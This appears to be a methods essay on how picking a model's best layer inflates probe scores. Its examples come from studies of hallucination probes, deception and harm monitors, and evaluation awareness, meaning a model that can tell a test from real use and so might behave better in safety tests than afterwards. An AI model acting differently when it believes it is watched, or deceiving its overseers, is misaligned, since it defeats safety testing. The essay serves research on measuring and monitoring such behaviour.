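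Their preliminary runs tested every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more candidates, and reported the best layer's score. On prompts with three demonstrations, switching to the new procedure changed each task's average accuracy by between −0.021 and +0.004. Part of that change came from starting each probe's training differently, so it doesn't measure the effect of selection alone. Before collecting the data, they had planned to restate their preliminary results if the average optimism exceeded 0.03 and its correlation with depth exceeded 0.5, but neither did.

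*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* measured optimism by scoring the chosen layer again on different data. Its score is the partial correlation between the probe's output and the model's loss on each token, controlling for the model's confidence and the size of the activation. The study first ran one probe per layer to find a few candidate layers, then trained seven more probes at each candidate from different random starting points. It chose the layer with the highest average score and reported that average. Both steps used the same validation text, so averaging over starting points could not remove the sampling error from that text.

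Scoring the chosen layers on a separate test split changed the result by 4.3% on average across 12 models, or about 0.01 for a typical score of 0.25. This average ignores the direction of each change, so it would be above zero even if choosing the layer had not inflated the scores. Nine models scored lower on the test split and three scored higher, by at most 0.006, which is better but still weak evidence of inflation.

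The largest change was for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose score fell by 14.1%, from 0.275 to 0.236. Much of this could be due to differences in the probes' starting points, because the test score averaged three probes instead of seven. This model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.032 between starting points, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.022, and the fall of 0.039 is less than twice that.

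Neither of these language-model measurements is in AUROC, so they can't be compared directly with the EEG results. A change of 0.01 in accuracy or in a partial correlation doesn't necessarily correspond to a change of 0.01 in AUROC.

### A nested check that does not test the layer

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, probed 11 language models for whether an answer is correct, using TruthfulQA's 817 questions, and reported AUROC scores between 0.80 and 0.97 at each model's "optimal" layer. Their methods section describes a nested cross-validation for "layer/dimension selection" that found negligible bias (+0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large). However, the check did not include the choice of layer, so these figures are not good evidence about best-layer scores.

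The appendix describes a nested cross-validation that did not compare layers, so it doesn't measure how much choosing the layer added to the reported scores. Before fitting the classifier, Cho and colleagues reduced each activation to a few numbers, or dimensions, chosen for how strongly they vary with the label. They used the inner folds only to choose how many dimensions to keep, from ten options between 1 and 16. They then compared the resulting score with the score from ordinary cross-validation using 8 dimensions.

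It isn't a clear test of choosing the number of dimensions either, because the ordinary cross-validation used a fixed number, so its score was not the best of several. For GPT-2-Large, the paper's own results suggest that the −0.026 mostly reflects a poor choice of 8 dimensions. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.761 with 8 dimensions and 0.786 with 5, while the nested procedure, which could choose a better number than 8, scored 0.788. The negative figure therefore does not establish the paper's claim that ordinary cross-validation is conservative.

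A better comparison would subtract the nested score from the highest ordinary score. For Qwen2-7B, ordinary cross-validation scored 0.916 with 5 dimensions and the nested procedure scored 0.905, so the difference is at least 0.011 instead of 0.005. For GPT-2-Large, the same comparison gives at least −0.002. Both are small compared with the standard deviation across folds, which was about 0.04 to 0.05. To test the choice of layer as well, the researchers would have to let the inner folds choose among layers and compare the result with the best layer's ordinary score. A nested check in the LayerMix study gave a difference of at most 0.010.

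### A best block chosen on the test data

Aiersilan's study of hallucination in quantized models (models stored with less numerical precision to save memory) reports scores for the "best block", the layer with the highest test-split AUROC averaged over three random seeds. It does not include a validation-selected layer for comparison. Each curve is based on only about 40 truthful and 40 hallucinated test answers.

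With 40 examples per class, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.036. If all 33 candidates for Llama or Mistral were equally good, the best score would be about 0.024 too high if their errors had a correlation of 0.9, and about 0.075 too high if their errors were independent. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed block per model, such as block 15 for Llama, would lower AUROC by at most 0.02 on any benchmark. This suggests that 0.024 is the more realistic figure, although the suggested blocks come from the same test curves.

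The study's main comparison is between these probes and detectors that sample several new answers from the model. In every combination of model and benchmark, the best probe beat the best sampling-based detector by at least 0.367. Selection optimism cannot account for this, since even an inflation of 0.075 would only reduce the smallest lead to about 0.29.

The size of the lead depends much more on how the study set up the comparison. The probe receives activations computed from the benchmark's truthful or hallucinated answer. The sampling-based detectors receive only the prompt, generate new answers and measure how much these differ, so their scores cannot distinguish the benchmark's truthful answer from its hallucinated one. Their AUROC should be close to 0.5 however well they measure the model's uncertainty. Aiersilan makes the same point and expects these methods to do better at judging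 answers that the model itself generated.

Attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention, is a fairer comparison because it is computed with the supplied answer in the model's input. On HaluEval-QA, a question-answering benchmark that provides background knowledge, it scored between 0.866 and 0.941, while every probe scored at least 0.997. For Llama, the small nonlinear probes scored about 0.998 at every block from about 12 to 24, so their lead over attention entropy hardly depends on which block the study picked. The best scores of the linear and nonlinear probes never differed by more than 0.010, which is less than the likely inflation on TruthfulQA, so this evidence gives little reason to prefer either kind.

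The study's data split is a more serious concern than its choice of layer. The split balanced the classes but did not keep items with the same prompt together. The synthetic benchmark draws on 78 facts, such as the capital of France, so its 400 items must use many facts more than once. A random split will put most of those facts in both the training and test sets. This could raise the scores at many layers, and choosing the layer on validation data from the same split would not correct it.

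### Why the measurements differ so much

Part of the spread comes from the size of the evaluation data. The EEG differences shrink from 0.075 on 159 windows to 0.011 on 2,600. If sampling error were the only cause and everything else were equal, about 16 times as many windows would shrink the difference about fourfold. It shrank nearly sevenfold, so size does not explain all of the change.

The number of independent sources matters at least as much. Acharya and colleagues' tasks each used between 405 and 757 different words, whereas all of APAVA's test windows came from four people. Text can have the same problem as brain recordings, because tokens from one document are related. The observability study counts every token as an example, but resampling whole documents for Qwen 2.5 7B gave a 95% interval of 0.215 to 0.270 for the score, which is wide for a dataset with so many tokens.

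Grouping also affects which layer appears best. In an early version of their experiment, Acharya and colleagues used only about 100 words and split the examples at random. A probe for a word's most frequent letter reached an accuracy of 1.000 on Qwen3-8B, peaking at layer 2, because it could memorise words that appeared in both training and test data. When each word was kept in one fold, accuracy fell to 0.358, barely above the 0.309 from always guessing the most common answer. With a list of 6,000 words, still grouped, it rose to 0.845. The runs also differed in the number of examples and the spacing of layers, so grouping alone doesn't explain the changes. Still, the original error was many times larger than the 0.019 from choosing a layer, and it put the peak in the wrong part of the network.

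The choice of layer also matters little when the layer curve is flat, because every layer the validation data might plausibly choose has nearly the same test score as the test-selected layer. For Llama 3.2 3B, the observability study found low scores at every depth and reported layer 0 as the best. On the test split, layer 0 scored 0.088 and layer 27, at the opposite end of the network, scored 0.104, a difference of only 0.016. On APAVA, by contrast, test scores differed greatly between layers, so choosing a layer based on other people's recordings could lower the test score substantially.

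Scores close to the maximum leave less room for inflation. Acharya and colleagues' probes for a word's first letter had an average accuracy of about 0.994, so picking a luckier layer could add at most about 0.006 on average, which helps explain why some of their tasks show almost no inflation. But inflation can still be large when the best layer's score is high. LaBraM's best layer on APAVA had a test AUROC of 0.989, while the layer chosen on validation data scored only about 0.81 on the same four people.

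## A worked case: ranking models by their best layer

Researchers also use best-layer scores to compare whole models. Four papers do this, or laid the groundwork for it, in studying evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability might behave better in a safety test than afterwards. The papers use nearly the same probes and the same labelled prompts, yet two of them reach different conclusions about whether larger models are better at this.

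The prompts come from Stages-Oversight, part of the Situational Awareness Dataset that Laine and colleagues published in 2024. It has 200 test prompts and 200 deployment prompts. *Revising Stages-Oversight Reveals Greater Situational Awareness in LLMs* (2025) gives benchmark questions as an example of test prompts and real-world user inputs as an example of deployment prompts.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, probed a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They fitted the probe on 203 separate entries, such as a question asking whether the model knows it is being evaluated, with the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". They ran the model on each question with each answer attached and, at every layer, computed the difference-of-means direction from the "deployment" answers to the "testing" answers. To score a Stages-Oversight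 prompt, they projected each token's activation onto this direction and averaged the results.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore did not use the 400 prompts to fit this probe, but they did use them to choose its layer. They had 480 probes, one for each combination of six training data versions and 80 layers, and for each version they kept the layer with the highest Stages-Oversight AUROC. The six selected probes scored between 0.642 and 0.829. The probe from the 203 entries scored 0.816 at layer 23, while random directions at that layer scored 0.517. Ranking the prompts by length gave 0.584, and ranking them by their number of special characters gave 0.598.

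The comparison with random directions favours the probe, because its score is the best of 80, while the random directions were scored only at layer 23. But four of the six winning probes came from layer 23 or 24, which would be unlikely if the peaks were only noise. Nguyen and colleagues also applied the probes to other datasets, including school mathematics problems and real ChatGPT conversations, without choosing a new layer or cut-off for each one. Those results are accuracies, so they can't be compared with the 0.816.

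### A power law and its exceptions

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues extended the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each model by how far its best layer's AUROC was from 0.5, in either direction, and reported that this distance grows with model size as a power law. They suggest using the law to forecast the behaviour of larger models, but give no exponent in the text.

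They left Qwen models out of the main analysis. Qwen's scores did not rise with size, and its best layers tended to be late in the network. They suspected that contamination (exposure to benchmark questions during training) was the cause. They name only ten models from other families, so the 15 probably include some Qwen models. Contamination may be a good reason to exclude a model, but they suspected it partly because of the scores themselves, so excluding Qwen made an upward trend more likely.

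Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models. Two contamination checks found no sign that the models had memorised the Stages-Oversight prompts. As model size increased, the best layer's AUROC went up and down in Qwen 2.5 and fell steadily in Gemma 2.

| Model | Parameters | Best layer's AUROC | Relative depth of that layer |
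|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 |

With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. Sampling error can't plausibly explain Gemma's fall of 0.170 and is unlikely to explain Qwen's drop between 3B and 7B. The difference between Qwen's 14B and 32B models is too small to interpret. Gemma 2 27B's best layer separated the prompts no better than the count of special characters did.

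These results are good evidence against a power law that holds for every family. They don't contradict Chaudhary and colleagues' results for the families in their main analysis (Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1). Qwen 2.5 is the only family in both papers, and both found no steady rise there.

### High peaks and middling averages

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the best layer's AUROC and the average AUROC over all layers for each of 36 model variants. The best layers scored between 0.595 and 0.860, with a mean of 0.729, while the layer averages had a mean of 0.526. For 25 of the 36 variants, the layer average was within 0.05 of 0.5, and for 12 it was below 0.5.

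Nayan and colleagues take a large gap between a model's peak and average AUROC to mean that the signal is concentrated in particular layers. That may be true of some models, but the gap can also arise when some layers score above 0.5 and others below it. Gemma 3 4B Instruct has a peak of 0.755 and an average of 0.465 over 33 layers, so its other 32 layers average about 0.456. Some of those layers must therefore score below 0.5, which means they tend to rank the prompts in the wrong order.

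Manek gives a reason to expect this. The direction comes from answer tokens, but the score is an average over the tokens of a prompt, and a direction that points towards "testing" on answer tokens may not do so on prompt tokens. Layers that score well below 0.5 are still informative, so an average AUROC near 0.5 across layers doesn't prove that the layers lack information. But if the sign varies unpredictably from layer to layer, picking the highest AUROC partly favours layers where the sign happened to be right.

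### How high could arbitrary directions score?

Results from *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) can be used to estimate how much picking the best layer could have raised the peaks. They fitted a probe for QwQ-32B on 280 of the 400 Stages-Oversight prompts and scored it on the other 120. It did best at layer 63, with an AUROC of 0.814. Ten random directions at the same layer had a mean AUROC of 0.476, with a standard deviation of 0.102.

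The expected AUROC of a random direction is 0.5, and 0.476 is well within chance variation of that. The spread is surprisingly large. With 60 prompts of each kind, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.053, about half of what Feng and colleagues found. The rest of the spread probably comes from broad differences between test and deployment prompts that random directions pick up to varying degrees, as in Llorente-Saguer's study of harmful prompts.

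Suppose every layer's probe were no better than a random direction, and the spread of 0.102 applied to every layer and model. The expected best score would then depend on how many layers are effectively independent.

| Independent layers | Expected best AUROC | Level that 1 model in 20 would exceed | Expected best AUROC if the sign is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

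The last column applies to a measure like Chaudhary and colleagues', which counts an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7. Picking the best layer favors deeper models, which could also add to an upward trend with size. If all layers were independent, the best layer's expected distance from 0.5 would be about 0.06 greater for an 80-layer model than for a 16-layer model.

Nayan and colleagues report 36 peak AUROCs, of which 35 are above 0.62 and 24 are above 0.70. If each model had five independent layers, about two of the 36 peaks would exceed 0.74 by chance. Sixteen do, so the peaks as a group would be hard to explain without some signal. If each model had 25 independent layers, about two would exceed 0.79 by chance. Three do, as we would expect from arbitrary directions.

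The number of independent layers is unknown. These models have between about 16 and 48 layers, and neighbouring layers share much of their content, so 25 is probably too high for most of them, but five could be too low. When Feng and colleagues scored a second direction, fitted on 16 pairs of contrasting phrases, the five best layers were 44, 45, 7, 8 and 19, which suggests that the score was high in at least three separate regions.

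The spread is also uncertain, because ten directions are few enough to be compatible with a standard deviation anywhere from 0.07 to 0.19. They all come from one late layer of one model, and other layers may behave differently. The calculation shows that a best-layer score of about 0.70 is weak evidence of evaluation awareness unless it is compared with the best scores of random directions across the same layers, though it can't show that a particular model's peak is due to chance.

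### Where two papers probed the same models

Four model sizes appear in both Manek's paper and the one by Nayan and colleagues, which allows a more direct check. The table converts Manek's relative depths to layer numbers, which may differ by one from the other paper's numbering.

| Model | Manek | Nayan and colleagues, base version | Nayan and colleagues, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
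| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873, layer 6 | 0.770, layer 14 | 0.860, layer 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694, layer 12 | 0.757, layer 2 | 0.696, layer 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756, layer 23 | 0.675, layer 16 | 0.687, layer 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660, layer 41 | 0.755, layer 4 | 0.707, layer 4 |

Manek's results for the two Llama models nearly match those for the instruction-tuned versions. Manek doesn't state which version the study used, but the match suggests it was the instruction-tuned one. The peaks are therefore not an accident of one research group's code. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 32B peaks at layer 2, as did Manek.

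This agreement is weaker evidence against selection optimism than it looks, because the studies drew their evaluation data from the same 400 prompts. If layer 6 happened to suit those prompts, it would score highest in both studies, and both scores would be too high. Repeating the measurement on the same prompts shows that the calculation is reproducible, but testing whether the peak at layer 6 is reproducible requires new prompts.

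The two papers' results for Gemma 2 conflict on where the signal is strongest in the 9B model and on whether that model ranks above the 2B model. In Manek's study, the 9B model peaks at the end of the network and scores 0.096 lower than the 2B model. In the other study, both versions of the 9B model peak at layer 4 and score higher than their 2B counterparts.

Several differences in method could be responsible. The version of the model matters, as the Llama rows show. Nayan and colleagues used a subset of unstated size from Stages-Oversight. They also describe averaging the scores across tokens, whereas Manek left out the token that marks the beginning of the text. That token's activation is the same for every prompt, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Including it adds to the average a fixed amount divided by the number of tokens, so the score depends partly on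 the prompt's length. Where that activation is very large, length could dominate the ranking of prompts.

### How stable are the peaks?

Nayan and colleagues ran each Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode on and off, which changes the prompt format but not the weights. This comparison happens to test how stable the best layer is. For the 14B model, the best layer moved from 33 with the mode off to 6 with it on, although the AUROC changed by only 0.012. For the 8B model, it moved from 20 to 4. For two of the five sizes, it moved by at most one layer.

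They also reworded the Stages-Oversight items in three ways for ten Gemma models. Six models kept the same best layer throughout, and no model's best layer moved by more than two layers. But the reworded versions kept the same underlying items, so any luck in the original choice of layer could carry over. On a second dataset of test and deployment prompts, which varied format separately from purpose, six of the ten best layers moved by at least eight layers, including Gemma 3 12B Instruct's, which moved from layer 16 to layer 47.

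The ranking changed too. On Stages-Oversight, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models scored 0.680, 0.755 and 0.810 at 1B, 4B and 12B, in line with the upward trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported. On the second dataset, they scored 0.745, 0.673 and 0.728. Across all ten Gemma models, the rank correlation between the two sets of peak scores is 0.39, which is not clearly different from zero with so few models. Some change is expected because the second dataset is a different kind of test, but a ranking of models by "evaluation awareness" should be more stable across prompts than this.

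Manek's conclusion that the signal moves from late layers to early ones as models grow depends even more on where the peak is. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is layer 1. Manek describes counting layers from 1 and reading the activation at each layer's input, which for layer 1 is the raw embedding. At that point, the answer token's vector depends only on whether the answer is A or B, so the fitted direction could be just the difference between the two letters' embeddings. It still separates the prompts with an AUROC of 0.754, possibly because benchmark questions often contain lettered options.

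If the numbering starts from 0, the activation comes after one layer of processing and this objection is weaker. Feng and colleagues excluded the embeddings from their own search because there were equal numbers of A and B answers, which made the difference of means at the embeddings exactly zero.

### What a separate layer choice would have settled

None of the four papers chose the layer on one set of Stages-Oversight prompts and reported its AUROC on another. Nguyen and colleagues came closest by applying their chosen layer to other datasets. Feng and colleagues call their 120 prompts held-out, and the prompts were separate from those used for fitting, but they used the same 120 both to choose the layer and to calculate the reported AUROC of 0.814.

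With 400 prompts, a researcher could choose the layer on 200 and score it on the other 200, then swap the halves. This would remove the upward bias from choosing and scoring the layer on the same prompts, which is probably modest here. For 25 equally good layers with an AUROC of 0.75 on all 400 prompts, the bias would be about 0.05 if the layers' errors were independent and 0.015 if they were correlated at 0.9. Gemma 2's fall in Manek's study would very likely remain, but some of the closer rankings might change. Comparing the layers chosen on the two halves would also show whether a peak at layer 1 or layer 41 is stable enough to need an explanation.

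Choosing the layer on separate prompts would not remove the advantage of having many arbitrary directions to choose from. Much of the spread in the random directions' scores comes from real differences in how well they separate the two kinds of prompts, and a direction that separates them by detecting length or format would also do so on new prompts. Under the same assumptions as before, with 25 independent layers, the best layer's random direction would have an average AUROC of about 0.69 on the 200 prompts used to choose it and about 0.66 on the other 200. Ruling out this advantage as the explanation for a high score requires a null distribution in which random directions go through the same search over layers.

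The same advantage affects another of the papers' conclusions. Manek's paper and the one by Nayan and colleagues both report that models encode the difference between testing and deployment more strongly than their answers show. Both compare the probe score from the best of many layers with a single behavioural score, which is an accuracy in Manek's paper and an AUROC on a different dataset in the other. If arbitrary directions can reach 0.62 to 0.70, many models whose answers are near chance would appear to encode more than their answers show, even if the probes had found nothing.

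These probes are a poor way to measure hidden knowledge, though it may well exist. For Gemma 2 9B Instruct, the best layer of the transferred probe scored 0.707. Nayan and colleagues also trained a logistic regression probe directly on Stages-Oversight prompts, which scored 0.996 on held-out prompts. Much of that score may come from format, but the activations clearly contain far more information about the labels than the transferred probe captures. Ranking models by the transferred probe therefore mostly compares how well a direction fitted on 203 short questions happens to transfer to each model's activations for other prompts.

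## Choosing the layer without the evaluation data

To avoid selection optimism, a researcher has to choose the layer using examples that play no part in the reported score. There are four common ways to do this. They require fitting anywhere from one probe to several hundred, and they don't all estimate the same thing. The examples below assume 1,000 labelled statements, half of them true, and a 32-layer model whose activations the researcher has already saved.

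### A layer fixed in advance

1. Choose a layer before looking at any results, for example the middle one.
2. Fit a probe at that layer on the training set.
3. Score it on the test set.

This requires fitting only one probe. Its test AUROC is an unbiased estimate of its AUROC on new data from the same distribution.

The disadvantage is that another layer may be better. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained hallucination probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three datasets. The middle layer had an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer and about 0.92 for the last layer. They chose the best layer by its evaluation scores, so using the middle layer probably lowers AUROC by slightly less than 0.011.

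A layer copied from earlier work may not suit a new study. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 for detecting high-stakes conversations, 39% of the way through the network. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* used examples from the same training dataset with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and chose layer 20 of 32, 62.5% of the way through. The two studies also used different kinds of probe and different selection scores, so the models may not be the only reason for the gap.

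A layer taken from an earlier paper also counts as fixed in advance only if that paper chose it using other data. Suppose the earlier paper found that layer 14 of a model scored highest on TruthfulQA. If a new paper uses layer 14 of the same model and reports its TruthfulQA score, that score still has much of the upward bias, even if the new paper's researchers never compared layers.

### A separate validation set

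1. Divide the statements into 700 for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing.
2. Fit a probe at each of the 32 layers on the training set.
3. Score all 32 probes on the validation set and pick the highest.
4. Score that probe, and no other, on the test set.

This takes 32 fits. The selected probe's test AUROC is an unbiased estimate of its performance on new data, unlike its validation AUROC.

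A small validation set makes the choice noisier, but this usually lowers the chosen layer's true AUROC only slightly. Suppose two layers have true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.88, and the validation set has 50 statements of each class. If the errors in the two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 0.014. The worse layer then scores higher about 8% of the time, and the average loss in true AUROC is less than 0.002. A much worse layer would be chosen even less often.

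Choosing the layer on separate data prevents selection bias only as long as the researcher doesn't act on the test score. If the score is disappointing and the researcher switches from last-token to mean pooling and tests again, reporting the higher of the two test scores reintroduces the bias.

### Cross-validation inside the training set

1. Set aside 200 statements for testing.
2. Run five-fold cross-validation on the other 800 at every layer.
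3. Pick the layer with the highest average AUROC.
4. Fit a new probe at that layer on all 800 statements.
5. Score it on the 200 test statements.

Step 2 takes 160 fits and step 4 takes one. The result can be interpreted the same way as with a separate validation set, but the choice of layer uses 800 statements instead of 100, and the final probe is trained on all 800.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chose its detection layers this way, taking the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data. It selected layer 12 for deception (AUROC 1.000), layer 20 for high stakes (0.949) and layer 19 for sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false claim (0.940). The best high-stakes probe scored 0.774 on real conversations, but these are a different kind of text from the synthetic training prompts, so the drop doesn't measure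 the bias from selecting the layer.

The study compared layers using only the difference-of-means probe, which is fast to compute, and then used the chosen layer for logistic regression and for a probe with learned pooling. It describes this as a mild bias towards difference-of-means. The other two probes might have done better at different layers, but sharing a layer can only lower their scores, so the layer choice does not inflate their results.

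### Nested cross-validation

When data are scarce, setting aside a test set takes away examples needed for training. Nested cross-validation uses every example to test one probe and to train others.

1. Divide all 1,000 statements into five outer folds of 200.
2. Set one outer fold aside. Divide the other 800 statements into three inner folds, cross-validate all 32 layers on them, and pick the best layer.
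3. Fit a probe at that layer on all 800 statements and score it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other four outer folds.
5. Average the five AUROCs.

For each outer fold, step 2 takes 3 × 32 = 96 fits and step 3 takes one, so the total is 5 × 97 = 485.

| Procedure | Probe fits | What the reported AUROC estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Layer fixed in advance | 1 | The probe at that layer |
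| Separate validation set | 32 | The probe at the selected layer |
| Five-fold cross-validation, then one test | 161 | The probe at the selected layer |
| Nested cross-validation, five outer and three inner folds | 485 | The whole procedure of selecting a layer and fitting a probe |

The procedure in the last row selects a layer separately in each outer fold, so the five folds might use layers 14, 15, 14, 13 and 15. Their average estimates how well the whole procedure, including layer selection, would perform on average on new datasets of about the same size, rather than how well a probe at any single layer would perform. The estimate is slightly pessimistic because each probe trains on 800 statements, whereas the final probe can use all 1,000.

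Nested cross-validation also doesn't produce a final probe. To get one, the researcher repeats the layer selection on all 1,000 statements and fits a probe at the selected layer, which takes another 97 fits in total. The published score applies to that probe because the same procedure produced both.

Researchers should list the layers that the outer folds selected, because similar choices, such as layers 13, 14 and 15, support a claim about the middle of the network. If the folds selected layers 3, 14 and 29, the average AUROC is just as valid, but the results don't support a claim about any particular part of the network.

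Researchers should compute AUROC within each outer fold and then average the results, because probes from different layers can have scores on different scales. If one layer's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 50, a single ranking of all the scores would mostly reflect which layer each score came from.

Nested cross-validation gives a more precise score than a single test set. If the AUROC is about 0.9, a single test set with 100 statements of each class gives a standard error of 0.023. Nested cross-validation scores all 500 statements of each class, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.010 if the five probes were equally good. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the training sets overlap and the choice of layer varies.

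### Is nesting "overzealous"?

Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, argue that people can usually choose a classifier without nested cross-validation. Their argument is about making a good choice, and it does not justify reporting the best cross-validated score as an unbiased estimate.

They tested 12 kinds of classifier on 115 two-class datasets, splitting each dataset in half six times. On one half, they chose a classifier once by nested cross-validation and once by "flat" cross-validation, which tunes each classifier and scores it on the same folds. They measured the accuracy of both choices on the other half. The two choices matched 62% of the time, compared with 8% for a random choice. On average, their accuracies differed by less than the error in the nested cross-validation estimates.

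Wainer and Cawley acknowledge that scores from flat cross-validation are biased upward. They say their conclusion applies to practitioners who need a good classifier for a particular problem, not to scientists trying to show that one algorithm is better than another. For example, in their own rankings, gradient boosting, which had one more setting to tune than the two algorithms closest to it, came first by flat cross-validation but third by nested cross-validation.

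A paper that compares probes with a text classifier needs nested cross-validation. Someone who only wants to know which layer to use can skip the nesting, because the layer is chosen by ordinary cross-validation on all the data either way.

The argument against nesting is also weaker for probes because it depends on computing time. Lee and colleagues report that scoring every layer by five-fold cross-validation on 5,000 examples took about 30 seconds on one GPU. A nested run has about three times as many fits, 485 in total, so it should take a few minutes at most. The number of fits grows with the number of options. Trying two pooling methods and five penalty strengths at each layer would require 4,805 fits with the same folds, which is still practical for linear probes.

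The evidence covers only classifiers with at most three settings to tune, and none of the datasets came from text. Wainer and Cawley are less confident about classifiers with many more settings.

### Keeping related examples together

A random split can put related examples on both sides of the split, which undermines all of these procedures. To prevent this, the researcher gives each family of examples a group label and puts each group entirely in one fold.

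How splitting a pair across folds affects the cross-validated score depends on the pair's labels. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* used deception training data in which each pair has the same partial statement of a fact after two system prompts, one telling the assistant to be honest and the other to be deceptive. A probe trained on only the honest copy could associate the fact itself with honesty and would then tend to misjudge the deceptive copy, so splitting such pairs can lower the score. Splitting rewordings that share a label usually raises it. The study's "pair-aware" cross-validation avoids both problems by keeping the two copies in the same fold.

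*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), a study of 15 models, uses broader "leak groups". A group contains prompts that differ only slightly, rewrites and their originals, and near-duplicates (prompts with an overlap of at least 0.8 on a standard measure). A fixed formula assigns each group to training or testing, and the study's code checks that no group appears in both. Prompts from real users are always used for testing.

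The right grouping depends on the claim. Grouping by pair tests whether a probe works on new statements about familiar topics. A claim that it works on new topics requires holding out whole topics, and a claim that it works on data from new sources requires holding out whole sources. Broader groupings leave fewer groups. The sycophancy training data cover only four domains (cities, translations, companies and general claims), so grouping by domain allows at most four folds.

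Nested cross-validation needs to keep related examples in the same fold at both levels. If the outer folds split them up, the reported score is wrong. If only the inner folds do, the score is still a fair estimate of the procedure's performance, but the procedure may choose a worse layer. It will tend to favour layers where a probe can recognise familiar items, as in Acharya and colleagues' early experiment, where repeated words produced a false peak at layer 2.

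Stratification, which balances the classes in each fold, doesn't replace grouping. Lee and colleagues used stratified folds for 4,135 TruthfulQA examples. The benchmark has 817 questions, or about five answers per question. If the folds weren't grouped by question, almost every held-out answer had another answer to the same question in the training folds, and nesting alone wouldn't correct this.

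Leave-one-out cross-validation causes a different problem. It trains on all the examples except one, scores that one, and repeats this for every example. AUROC can't be computed from a single example, so the researcher has to rank scores from different probes, which trained on slightly different class proportions. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the probe for a held-out positive trains on 49 positives and 50 negatives, which makes it slightly less likely to predict "positive". The probe for a held-out negative is slightly more likely to predict "positive", because it trains on 50 positives and 49 negatives.

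Suppose a layer has no signal and a strong penalty has shrunk the probe's weights almost to zero. Every held-out positive then gets a probability of about 49/99 = 0.495, and every held-out negative gets about 50/99 = 0.505. Every negative scores higher than every positive, so the AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. This difference of about 0.01 would hardly matter at a layer whose scores vary widely, but at weak layers it could make a layer curve dip well below 0.5, which looks like a reversed signal.

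One solution is to hold out one positive and one negative together, score both with the same probe, and count how often the positive gets the higher score. Doing this for all 2,500 pairs at 32 layers would take 80,000 fits. Five balanced folds would take only 160, and they also avoid the problem if the researcher computes AUROC separately in each fold.

### Ties between layers

On an easy dataset, many layers can have a cross-validated AUROC of almost 1, so the data provide little basis for choosing between them. In the deception study, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, and layers 12 and 13 both scored exactly 1.000. The study's rule was to take the earliest of the highest-scoring layers, which gave layer 12. This rule makes the choice reproducible, but it doesn't show that layer 12 is better than layer 13.

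If researchers don't state a rule for breaking ties, the software usually applies one. Many programs return the first maximum they find, so the order of the settings can decide the result. For example, Mishra and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to choose both the layer and the penalty strength for their harm probes. With 100 training examples per class, every penalty strength had an AUROC of about 1.

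They treat settings within 0.001 of each other as tied and choose the one with the lowest log-loss. If ties remain, they take the weakest penalty and then the middle layer. Log-loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. It can separate probes with the same AUROC. A probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 has a log-loss of 0.105, while one that gives 0.55 has a log-loss of 0.598, although both rank the examples perfectly.

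Taking the first maximum instead would have selected the strongest penalty in the list, which shrinks the probe until it points in almost exactly the difference-of-means direction. Mishra and colleagues tested both versions on reworded prompts, using activations at the last token before the model's reply. They set each probe's cut-off so it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused.

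| Rule for ties | Harmful prompts detected | Link to the model's own refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss, then weakest penalty, then middle layer | 0.403 | 0.250 |
| First maximum | 0.479 | 0.443 |

The last column measures how closely each model's probe follows that model's own decisions to refuse. It would be 0 for a probe whose scores were the same in every model, and it is 0.493 for the model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal. The first-maximum rule gives a detection rate 0.076 higher, even though the settings had nearly the same cross-validation scores. However, its probe also follows the model's refusal decisions much more closely.

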